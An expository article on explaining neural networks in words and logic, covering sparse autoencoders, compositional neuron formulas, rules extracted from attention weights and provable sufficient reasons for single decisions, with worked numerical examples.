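# Natural-Language and Logical Explanations of Neural Networks

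## What it means to explain a network in words or in logic

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculations. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's numbers (its weights) until the outputs fit a large set of examples, so no programmer writes the resulting rules. To explain a trained network is to state, in a form people can use, what all or part of it computes. The explanation may be ordinary prose, formulas and rules, or a mathematical proof about the network's outputs.

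Anyone who has a network's weights can recompute every step. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observed in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. But those facts are long lists of numbers that don't help anyone understand the principles at work. It is more useful to ask when a simpler account in human concepts is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the network computes and doesn't just sound plausible.

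### Neurons, features and a small example

A neuron is a computing unit. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and (in the most common design) outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel. In a layer of two neurons that both receive the numbers *a* and *b*, the first might compute 2*a* − *b* − 2 and the second *a* + *b*. When *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, they output 3 and 4. These outputs are the neurons' activations, and the list (3, 4) is the layer's activation.

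Suppose this layer is part of a network that processes text. Text about cats produces activations such as (5, 0), text about cars produces (0, 5), and Korean text produces (3, 4) or (6, 8). The first neuron is active for both cats and Korean, which makes it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a real example, a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one layer can contain both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single pattern.

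Each pattern in the example corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations: (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars, and (0.6, 0.8) for Korean. A direction that responds to some pattern in the input is a feature. Only the first two features here coincide with neurons. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how active a feature is by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products. For Korean, that gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A description here is free-form language about what a neuron, feature or activation represents. In the paper's illustration, a direction that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" gets the description "city names".

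The toy layer holds three features in two neurons, which researchers call superposition. This makes activations ambiguous, because (3, 4) could also come from a text about cats and cars together. Superposition therefore helps only if features are rarely active at the same time. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive patterns, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one pattern, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error drops to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours a neuron that fires for two patterns, although it is harder to describe.

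A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, an activation *x* goes through two steps:

- coefficients: *c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), where the rows of the matrix *M* are the features, *b* is a list of constants and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero;
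- reconstruction: *x̂* = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + …, the features weighted by their coefficients.

Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + …). The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous coefficients. Both "3 of cats plus 4 of cars" and "5 of Korean" reconstruct the activation (3, 4) perfectly. The penalty is 7α for the first and 5α for the second, so training favours the single feature.

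Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a list of 4,096 features, though they trained lists of up to 131,072. The method doesn't determine which of these lists is the true one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two assumptions that may fail: that networks represent things as directions, and that sparse features are the understandable ones. Features can also be narrower than their obvious names. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, and two others that are active on apostrophes in contexts such as "I'll" and "don't".

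### Four objects of explanation

"Explaining the network" can refer to four different tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the next.

The smallest object to explain is a single unit, a neuron or a feature, and the task is to describe what makes it active across many inputs and what it does when active. A second task is to explain the network's internal state on one input, which involves every unit in a layer at once. In the toy layer, this means explaining what (3, 4) stands for on this particular sentence. A third task is to explain a single decision, such as why a network refused one loan application and which facts in the application were enough to produce the refusal. A fourth is to explain behaviour over all inputs, as in the claim that a network always returns the sum of three numbers.

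An accurate description of a unit may not explain any of the network's decisions, since thousands of other units also contribute to the output. A correct explanation of one decision may not hold for another input. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of what to explain as a hypothesis in its own right, because a method for finding meaningful neurons will tend to find some whether or not the computation is organised by neurons. Compositional formulas and automatically written English descriptions mostly concern units, while proofs mostly concern behaviour over a whole range of inputs.

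### Expressiveness and precision

The expressiveness and precision of a language both affect how well it can explain a network. A more expressive language can state a wider range of patterns at a length people can read. A more precise language leaves fewer cases where it is unclear what a statement predicts.

Both terms were used earlier in the study of controlled languages, which are restricted versions of English and other natural languages. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, graded languages from 1 to 5 on each property, defining precision as the degree to which a text's meaning follows from its symbols alone. English scores 5 for expressiveness and 1 for precision. Propositional logic, which joins simple yes/no statements with "and", "or" and "not", scores the reverse. But a language can be more expressive without being less precise. First-order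 logic, which can also express statements about all objects and the relations between them, scores 3 for expressiveness with its meaning still fully fixed, and second-order logic scores 4.

Plain wording does not make an explanation precise. In *The Controlled Natural Language of Randall Munroe's Thing Explainer* (2016), Kuhn assessed the language of a book that explains machines in a small vocabulary of simple words, and put it in the same class as unrestricted English.

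An invented neuron shows the difference. It receives one digit and produces these activations:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The table is itself an exact and correct explanation, but it is useless at scale. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word texts, and each would need its own column.

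An English phrase for the same neuron might be "small even numbers". It is short and easy to understand, but it is unclear whether 6 counts as small, and some readers would leave out 0.

A formula could be "*n* is even and *n* < 6". This gives a definite answer for all ten cases, but three are wrong because it includes 0 and omits 6 and 7. The formula is precise enough that anyone can find and correct these errors. The corrected version, "(*n* is even and 2 ≤ *n* ≤ 6) or *n* = 7", matches the neuron's active cases exactly. Each further exception would require another clause, and a formula with enough clauses would only restate the table.

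The example favors logic in one respect, because everybody agrees on what an even number is. A formula containing the term "legal text" is only as definite as that term. Kuhn left the link between symbols and the world out of his grading because he considered it a problem for every language.

### Predicting when a unit is active

One basic test treats an explanation as a set of predictions about which inputs activate a unit. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) formulated it for English descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and it works equally well for formulas. The tester decides which inputs the explanation covers, then counts the unit as active on any input where its activation is above zero.

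Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the explanation on which the unit is active. Recall is the share of the unit's active inputs that the explanation covers. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

For the digit neuron and the formula "*n* is even and *n* < 6":

- the formula covers 0, 2 and 4, and the neuron is active on two of these, so the precision score is 2/3, or 0.67;
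- the neuron is active on 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the formula covers two of these, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50;
- F1 is 0.57.

The phrase "small even numbers" can't be scored until somebody interprets it. If a reader takes it to mean 0, 2 and 4, its F1 score is 0.57, the same as the formula's. If the reader takes it to mean 2, 4 and 6, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 score is 0.86. The phrase therefore scores higher than the formula only under the second reading, which its wording does not specify.

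Bricken and colleagues ran a test of this sort on an SAE feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the text fragments on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active, so the result depends heavily on the activation threshold. Recall was weaker, as the feature did not activate on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a second feature was active instead. Scores also depend on which inputs the tester includes, because rare errors seldom appear in a random sample of text. Huang and colleagues therefore searched for inputs that could reveal each kind of error. On 300 highly rated neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, they measured an average precision score of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

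### Changing a unit to see what follows

A unit can be active whenever a concept is present and still not affect the output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network containing information that, by construction, plays no causal role. A probe, a small model trained to read information out of activations, could still recover it. Recovering information from a network therefore does not establish that the network uses it.

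The standard remedy is the interchange intervention. The experimenter replaces an internal value on one input with its value on another, then checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers and the hypothesis that some location in it holds the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6) the location should hold 9. The experimenter runs (1, 2, 3) again but inserts the location's activation from the second input. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If it stays at 6, the sum of the first two numbers does not reach the output through that location.

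Repeating this over many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the hypothesis agree. If they agree on every possible pair, and a matching test succeeds for the third number, then "add the first two, then add the third" is an exact abstraction of the network. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that high accuracy on a sample of pairs supports the correspondence for those pairs but does not establish that it is exact.

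The same operation can test an English description. To test whether a neuron represents years, an experimenter runs "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's value taken from "The year after 2000 is". If the description is correct, the output should be 2001. Huang and colleagues tried such swaps on groups of neurons that GPT-4's descriptions had linked to concepts such as verbs and locations. On most tasks, swapping those neurons had about as much effect as swapping neurons chosen at random.

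When features share neurons, what the experimenter swaps matters as much as whether the swap works. In the two-neuron layer, removing the Korean feature from (3, 4) leaves (0, 0), which has no content. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves (0, 4), which is what a text about cars would produce, so the output may well change for a reason unrelated to Korean. Hu and colleagues point out that in larger networks, later components can partly compensate for a disabled one, so a small effect does not prove that the component was unused. A large effect shows that a component matters, but not which operation it performs.

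### The two parts of the question

In principle, a logical formula can always be written for a trained network, because a finite table can be written out as one. The dispute over whether networks are too complex for logical explanation is therefore about how long the formula has to be. Even a network with a million weights can have an exact one-line explanation if it correctly adds three digits. The pessimistic case rests on exceptions, such as the digit 7 in the invented neuron, and on the thousands of features that even a layer of 512 neurons yields. The optimistic case is that networks contain higher-level variables, such as the intermediate sum, and that describing the network in terms of these leaves few exceptions.

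The other part of the question is whether words can explain a network without logic. Some evidence favours words. Bricken and colleagues used random strings of the letters A, T, C and G as a formal stand-in for "DNA sequence", but it missed sequences containing spaces, punctuation or gaps, which the feature itself picked up. Bricken and colleagues also thought a simple formal stand-in would be difficult to define at all for a topic such as fantasy games. Huang and colleagues point out that vagueness and dependence on context help make English expressive, but also make it unclear what an English explanation predicts. Both basic tests require someone to decide which inputs a phrase covers before measuring anything. If that decision always means writing a more exact statement, words depend on something like logic, but they may not if competent readers agree on the cases without one.

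## Describing parts of a network with formulas and rules

The invented digit neuron had only ten possible inputs, but a neuron in an image-recognition network responds to photographs. A formula describing such a neuron needs basic terms, such as "water" or "blue", and a record of where in each photograph they apply. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes both from a dataset of photographs whose contents people have outlined and named. It then picks the one concept whose outlines best match the places where the neuron is most active.

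A single concept is often not enough to describe a neuron, so Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their method explains one neuron at a time, unlike older methods that extract rules from a whole network.

### Matching a formula to a neuron

Mu and Andreas mainly studied a network that recognises types of scene, such as corridors and swimming holes. They looked at the 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer, which applies each neuron to every region of the image and so produces a grid of activations. For each neuron, they:

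1. stretched the grid to the size of the photograph, so that every pixel had an activation;
2. marked a pixel as "on" if its activation was among the neuron's highest 0.5% across the dataset, and "off" otherwise;
3. made a similar on/off mask for each of 1,105 concepts (scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours) from the human outlines;
4. combined concept masks pixel by pixel, so that "water AND NOT blue" is on wherever "water" is on and "blue" is off;
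5. scored each formula by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that are on in both the formula's mask and the neuron's, divided by the number that are on in at least one of them.

The table below shows this for six pixels from different photographs. The on/off values for the neuron and the three single concepts come from an example in La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, but the concept names are invented.

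| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| harbour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| blue AND boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| (harbour AND NOT blue) OR boat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

"Boat" and the neuron are both on at pixels 1 and 2, and at least one of them is on at pixels 1 to 4, so the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. Network Dissection would choose "boat" because it is the best single concept. "Blue AND boat" raises the IoU to 0.67 by excluding pixel 4, where "boat" is on but the neuron is off.

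IoU penalises the same two errors as the F1 score, and F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). An IoU of 0.50 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

With over a thousand concepts, there are far too many possible formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which builds formulas step by step and keeps only the most promising. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum number of concepts.

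### What longer formulas added

For the scene network, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. For example, the best single label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Using three concepts raised this to 0.12, and using ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula described a fairly sensible category that "bullring" matched poorly: pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but not football fields.

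These scores are still low, partly because of the threshold. The neuron's mask covers only 0.5% of all pixels, so a formula that covers 5% of them cannot score above 0.1, even if it includes every pixel where the neuron is on. But the threshold doesn't explain why formulas also miss most of a neuron's strongest activity. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tested formulas of up to three concepts. They found that, on average, the neuron was on in 18% of the area its formula covered (precision), and the formula covered 15% of the area where the neuron was on (recall).

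A higher score for a longer formula is also weaker evidence than it looks. The best formula of up to ten concepts can't score lower than the best of up to three, because the larger set of candidates includes all the shorter formulas. La Rosa and colleagues warn that researchers can inflate IoU simply by allowing more concepts.

What the formulas said was often more useful than their scores. Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 31% of these neurons were polysemantic. The other 88 neurons seemed to respond to a meaningful combination:

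- 50 had formulas made of related words, for instance about towers or bathrooms;
- 28 responded to a visual pattern that the words did not obviously share, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", where the common element is vertical rails;
- 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that is not blue.

Mu and Andreas also tried the method on a small language network that takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here the basic concepts were the presence of particular words and parts of speech in either sentence, and the share of words the sentences had in common. A neuron counted as on whenever its activation was above zero. IoU kept rising as formulas grew past 30 concepts, so no short formula matched these neurons as well as the vocabulary allowed.

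Short formulas nevertheless exposed crude shortcuts. Neuron 39 was active when the hypothesis contained "nobody", and it pushed the network towards answering "contradicts". A formula of four concepts matched the neuron's activity with an IoU of 0.465. Mu and Andreas took a premise about three women preparing a meal and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The premise does not settle whether the new hypothesis is true, but the network switched its answer from "implies" to "contradicts", as they had expected from the formula.

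Formulas also suggested image edits that changed a network's answer. The neuron for water that is not blue contributed to the answer "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in several networks. Pasting an igloo into a corridor made the scene network answer "clean room", but other networks did not make this mistake. Such edits test whether a formula predicts the network's behaviour, which IoU does not measure. They are less decisive than interchange interventions because editing an image changes the activations of many neurons at once.

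A high IoU does not guarantee an informative formula either. Neuron 473 in the language network scored 0.586, higher than the "nobody" neuron, yet Mu and Andreas marked its meaning as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Almost every premise contains a noun, so the formula is true for most of the examples. It can score this well only because the neuron is also active on most of them.

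In the scene network, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the more accurate the network tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, accuracy tended to be lower for neurons with better-fitting formulas (−0.60). Mu and Andreas explain the difference by saying that the image concepts are relevant to recognising scenes, while a rule about single words is too simple for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On this reading, the language neurons that formulas fitted best were those where the network had learned something shallow.

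### Beyond the highest activations

Keeping only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations leaves out almost all of its activity. La Rosa and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that weaker activations also affect networks' decisions. They therefore sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. They used quick estimates of IoU to avoid most of the exact calculations, which cut the number of formulas they had to score per neuron from about 40,000 to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

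The average IoU over the five ranges was 0.15, against 0.08 for the original method at the same length. Most of this gain is misleading. The weakest range scored 0.27 and the strongest only 0.09. In the weakest range, 93% of the neurons received one of a few stock formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey". These formulas score well because common colours together cover a large part of most photographs, and so overlap well with any large, scattered set of pixels. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks.

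The stronger ranges were more informative. Neuron 455 responded to streets throughout, in increasingly specific contexts as its activation rose. Neuron 368 responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. When La Rosa and colleagues counted a neuron as polysemantic if the formulas for its different ranges were unrelated, the share rose from 31% to about 85%. They describe this judgement as subjective, so the exact number matters little, but the increase is large. A formula that explains a neuron's top activations may be wrong about the same neuron at half the strength.

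### How far beam search had fallen short

Beam search can miss the best formula by discarding a shorter formula that it builds on. In the six-pixel example, the best two-concept formulas are "blue AND boat" (0.67), "blue OR harbour" (0.60) and "boat OR harbour" (0.50). A search that keeps three candidates drops "harbour AND NOT blue", which matches only pixel 3 and scores 0.33. But adding "OR boat" to that formula gives 0.75, the highest score possible here with up to three concepts. The search instead returns a formula that scores 0.67.

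La Rosa and Gilpin built a search that cannot make this mistake. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach. It discards the partial formula only if this maximum is below a score that some other candidate is certain to reach. The search keeps "Harbour AND NOT blue" because a further concept could at best add only pixels 1 and 2, for an IoU of 1.

The method would discard almost nothing unless its optimistic figures were reasonably close to the truth, so La Rosa and Gilpin separate pixels with one concept label from pixels with several. For a pixel with one label, the effect of each connective is certain. Joining two different concepts with OR keeps the pixel, AND always removes it, and AND NOT keeps it if its label belongs to the left-hand side. Only pixels with several labels need an estimate.

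On La Rosa and Gilpin's hardest dataset, which has 1,198 often overlapping concepts, the guaranteed search took about 96 minutes per neuron, slightly less than an ordinary beam search. They estimate that trying every formula would take around 400 million hours.

With five candidates kept at each step and formulas of up to three concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of explanations in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, three common designs of image network. The formulas it missed fit only slightly better. Among the ResNet neurons where beam search disagreed with a search guaranteed to find the best formula, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the guaranteed search. For DenseNet, the averages were 0.039 and 0.041. Better searching therefore does little to improve the fit. If the formulas fit poorly, the cause must be the list of concepts,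 the limit on length, or neurons that no short formula fits.

In about a quarter of the DenseNet cases, the two formulas had the same IoU but a different structure. One such pair was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". They differ only for a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset contains no such photograph. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second formula because the first excludes a case that nobody has tested. The example shows a risk of using precise formulas, which give a definite result for every input, even when there is no evidence for it.

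### Rewriting attention in terms of features

All of these formulas record which concepts coincide with a neuron's activations, but they do not explain how the network produces those activations. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead derived rules from a network's weights, using SAE features as the basic terms.

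A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head divides its attention among all tokens up to the current one, in shares that add up to 1, and then adds up the information from those tokens in proportion to their shares. If *x*ᵢ is the activation at token *i*, the head's output at token *t* is:

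*y*ₜ = Σᵢ *a*ₜᵢ *W*ᵥ *x*ᵢ, where *a*ₜᵢ is proportional to exp(*x*ₜᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *x*ᵢ)

The three matrices *W* are learned weights. *W*_Q and *W*_K determine where attention goes, and *W*_V determines what a token contributes once it receives attention.

Friedman and colleagues replace each *x*ᵢ by its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, a sum of input features *d*ⱼ with coefficients *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), and ignore the reconstruction error. A further SAE, trained on the head's output, supplies the output features they want to explain. For an output feature *u*, multiplying out the sums leaves two kinds of number:

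- The value score of an input feature *j* is *d*ⱼᵀ *W*ᵥᵀ *u*. If it is positive, attending to a token with feature *j* raises the activation of *u*. If it is negative, attending to such a token lowers it.
- The attention score of a pair of features is *d*ⱼᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *d*ₖ. It measures how strongly a current token with feature *j* (the query) attends to a token with feature *k* (the key).

Both depend only on the weights and the learned features, so researchers can calculate them without running the network on any text. Earlier work traced how features combine but took the attention shares on a given text as fixed. Friedman and colleagues wanted to explain the shares as well.

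These scores give three types of rule. Friedman and colleagues illustrate them with a feature that makes the next word "English" more likely. The numbers here are invented. The current token is "speaks", and its attention score is 1 with "Vancouver", 2 with "Montreal" and 0 with itself. The value scores are 1 for "Vancouver", −0.5 for "Montreal" and 0 for "speaks". Every input feature has a coefficient of 1, and the example omits other words.

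| Text before "speaks" | Share of attention on "Vancouver" | Share on "Montreal" | Sum | Activation of the output feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.73 | – | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Vancouver, Montreal | 0.24 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Vancouver twice, Montreal once | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The first row is a skip-gram rule, "[Vancouver] … [speaks] → English". A skip-gram is a pair of items with any number of words between them. The rule holds when the pair's attention score and the key's value score are both positive.

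The second row is an absence rule, because the output feature is active only if "Montreal" is absent. Friedman and colleagues call an input feature like "Montreal" a distractor. It draws more attention than the skip-gram's key and has a negative value score. Most of its effect in this example comes from the attention it takes away, because even with a value score of zero, "Montreal" would reduce the activation from 0.73 to 0.24.

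In the third row, a second mention of "Vancouver" is enough to outweigh "Montreal". This is a counting rule because the result depends on how often each word occurs, not just whether it occurs.

### Fitting the rules to GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They trained a separate SAE on every attention head and examined 100 output features per head. With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs of key and query. For each output feature, they kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. One ranking used the product of the scores. The other used a small sample of text to measure how much the output feature's activation depends on each pair. The second ranking identified more of the active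 cases with fewer rules, but its precision score was somewhat lower.

The finished explanation of a feature is a list of skip-grams joined by "or", so it predicts that the feature is active if the text matches any of them. For some features, one skip-gram accounts for nearly all activations, as with a first-layer feature that is active on "then" after an earlier "If". Another first-layer feature, active in texts about cars, needs a longer list that includes "vehicle … cruise", "vehicle … sober" and "truck … seat".

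Friedman and colleagues conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. That is a long list for an explanation people are meant to read, but the researchers point out that the rules don't interact, so a reader can understand each one separately.

The test was also lenient. It compared the passages on which a feature was most active with random passages on which it was inactive. Because random text seldom contains near misses, the comparison favours recall over precision, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. The test also ignored the strength of the activation and gave a precision score of 1 to any list that never predicted an active case.

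In later layers the fit worsened and features needed more rules. Some features seem to require patterns of three or more items in sequence. Friedman and colleagues also suspect that SAE features may not be the best units for this purpose. Their rules also rest on simplifications that could fail in any layer. They treat one feature per token as decisive, although attention depends on all the features of both tokens together. For example, "then" might attend to "if" only when it is nearby, because features that encode position also affect attention. They also assume that the features that attract attention to a token determine what it contributes to the output. An output feature that is active after any adjective would break this assumption, because the token would attract attention through its position but contribute information about its meaning.

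The reported frequency of absence rules depends on what is counted. For the first layer, Friedman and colleagues report them in "over a fourth of features" in their abstract, but in over a third of skip-gram features in their introduction. The figures may use different totals, and since both are lower limits, they don't strictly conflict. In the results section, Friedman and colleagues report a distractor for the majority of skip-gram features. That count isn't limited to the first layer, and distractors become more common in higher layers, as the appendix shows, so a majority overall is compatible with a smaller share in the first layer.

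All three figures count features whose weights would allow suppression, based on a rough check of only the highest-scoring pair for each feature. Suppression had a chance to occur in between 5 and 25% of the passages that contained a feature's skip-gram, because those passages also contained its distractor.

To test whether distractors suppress activation, Friedman and colleagues took passages that matched a first-layer skip-gram and put the distracting word in front one to four times. The average activation fell further with each copy. This is better evidence than the scores alone because it confirms a prediction about what the network does on changed text. There is much less evidence for counting rules. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few, including one for a first-layer feature whose activation tends to be higher when "games" appears several times.

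### Suppression that top examples miss

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. This works badly for absence rules, because those passages will not include any in which a distractor has suppressed the feature.

One first-layer feature in GPT-2 small is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. It is inactive when the address contains "twitter", because that word draws attention away from "://". The value score for "twitter" is only −0.007, so the word works almost entirely by taking attention, much as "Montreal" mostly does in the invented example. Anyone reading the feature's top examples would call it a feature for web addresses, and could look through hundreds of them without noticing that addresses containing "twitter" are missing. Adding random inactive passages would hardly help, since few of them would contain a web address.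 The weights, by contrast, show directly that "twitter" is the word to test.

Like rules taken from the weights, Mu and Andreas's formulas can express absence, through AND NOT, and draw on cases where the neuron is off. But they can only reveal an exception that occurs in the dataset, as the ball pit in the dining room shows. Rules taken from the weights don't need an example of the exception, but they may include exceptions that hardly ever arise in real text. The 5 to 25% figure therefore matters as much as the number of features with a distractor.

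### Where the basic concepts come from

A term such as "bullring" means whatever the people who labelled the photographs took it to mean, and no formula can name a pattern that the dataset has no label for. The search that produced "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" had no label for vertical rails. The formula is precise, but a person had to look at the images to supply the phrase "vertical rails", which is shorter and more accurate. Some neurons may also look polysemantic only because the dataset has no label for what they respond to.

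*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes part of this restriction. Users can list any concepts, and a separate neural network marks where each one appears in the photographs. The resulting formulas fit about as well as those based on human outlines (for the strongest activations, an average IoU of 0.079 compared with 0.070). Users can also add a concept such as "vertical rails", but only if they already suspect it matters. The meaning of each term now depends on where the second network marks it, and that network has no logical explanation itself.

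Friedman and colleagues fully avoid human labels only in the first layer, where each input corresponds to a known token. In an attention-only transformer, rules for later layers could in principle build on those of earlier layers, but the lists would get longer and longer. GPT-2 small also has other layers between the attention layers, which the method has to leave out, so the translation back to tokens is incomplete. The term "[Canadian city]" in their illustration is an English description of a feature. The output features have no formal definition either, and Friedman and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, describing them from examples, which is the practice their rules were meant to replace.

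## Logical explanations of single decisions, with a guarantee

Formulas for neurons and rules for attention features nearly always have exceptions, but a single decision is easier to explain without any. If the network is small enough, a computer can pick out some of the input's values and prove that the decision stays the same as long as those values stay fixed, whatever the other values are.

A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of input values that guarantees a decision whatever the other values are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of journal software that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If that is a sufficient reason, the software would still have rejected the paper if anything else in it had been changed. A proof of this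 concerns that one decision, unlike proofs about a network's average performance.

### What the guarantee covers

Take a unit with four inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs "yes" when 3*a* + 2*b* + 2*c* + *d* is at least 4. On the input *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0, *d* = 1, the total is 6, so the output is "yes".

Knowing that *a* and *b* are 1 is enough to be sure of this output, because the total is then at least 5. Knowing that *a* and *d* are 1 is also enough, because the total is then at least 4. Knowing only that *a* is 1 is not enough, because if the other three inputs are 0, the total is 3 and the output is "no".

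Let *M* be the model, *x* the input and *S* a set of input positions. *S* is a sufficient reason for the decision *M*(*x*) if *M*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*) for every input *x*′ that has the same values as *x* at the positions in *S*.

The set of all inputs always meets this definition, so a useful reason must leave some inputs out. A reason is subset-minimal if dropping any one of its inputs makes it insufficient. The unit has two such reasons, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *d*}. Every sufficient reason must include *a*, because the other inputs contribute only 3 and the total must reach 4. Neither minimal reason includes *c*, because fixing it at 0 never helps the total reach 4.

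A smallest reason has the fewest inputs of any sufficient reason. {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *d*} are both smallest, but a subset-minimal reason is not always smallest. If the unit required a total of only 3, {*a*} would be sufficient, and so would {*b*, *d*}, which would be subset-minimal because neither input is enough alone, but not smallest because {*a*} has fewer inputs.

The guarantee has no exceptions, even for inputs that nobody has tested. But a single reason may not include every input that matters. Someone who sees only {*a*, *b*} might conclude that *d* played no part, and someone who sees only {*a*, *d*} might conclude the same about *b*, yet if *b* and *d* both become 0, the output changes to "no". The input *a* is arguably more important because it belongs to both reasons, so changing it alone changes the output.

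Requiring certainty also makes explanations longer. When *a* is 1, seven of the eight combinations of *b*, *c* and *d* give "yes". The single exception rules out "because *a* is 1" as an explanation, though many people would accept it.

### Freeing one input at a time

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to find a subset-minimal reason. The algorithm starts with every input fixed, then frees them one at a time, in some order, checking each time whether the decision can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes that input again; otherwise the input stays free for the rest of the search.

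For the example unit, the search in alphabetical order goes as follows:

| Input to free | Inputs still fixed | Lowest possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b*, *c*, *d* | 3 | fix *a* again |
| *b* | *a*, *c*, *d* | 4 | leave *b* free |
| *c* | *a*, *d* | 4 | leave *c* free |
| *d* | *a* | 3 | fix *d* again |

This yields {*a*, *d*}, while the reverse order yields {*a*, *b*}. The order also matters for real networks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues obtained reasons averaging 153 pixels when they started with the pixels that affected the network least, and 231 pixels when they went through the pixels in sequence.

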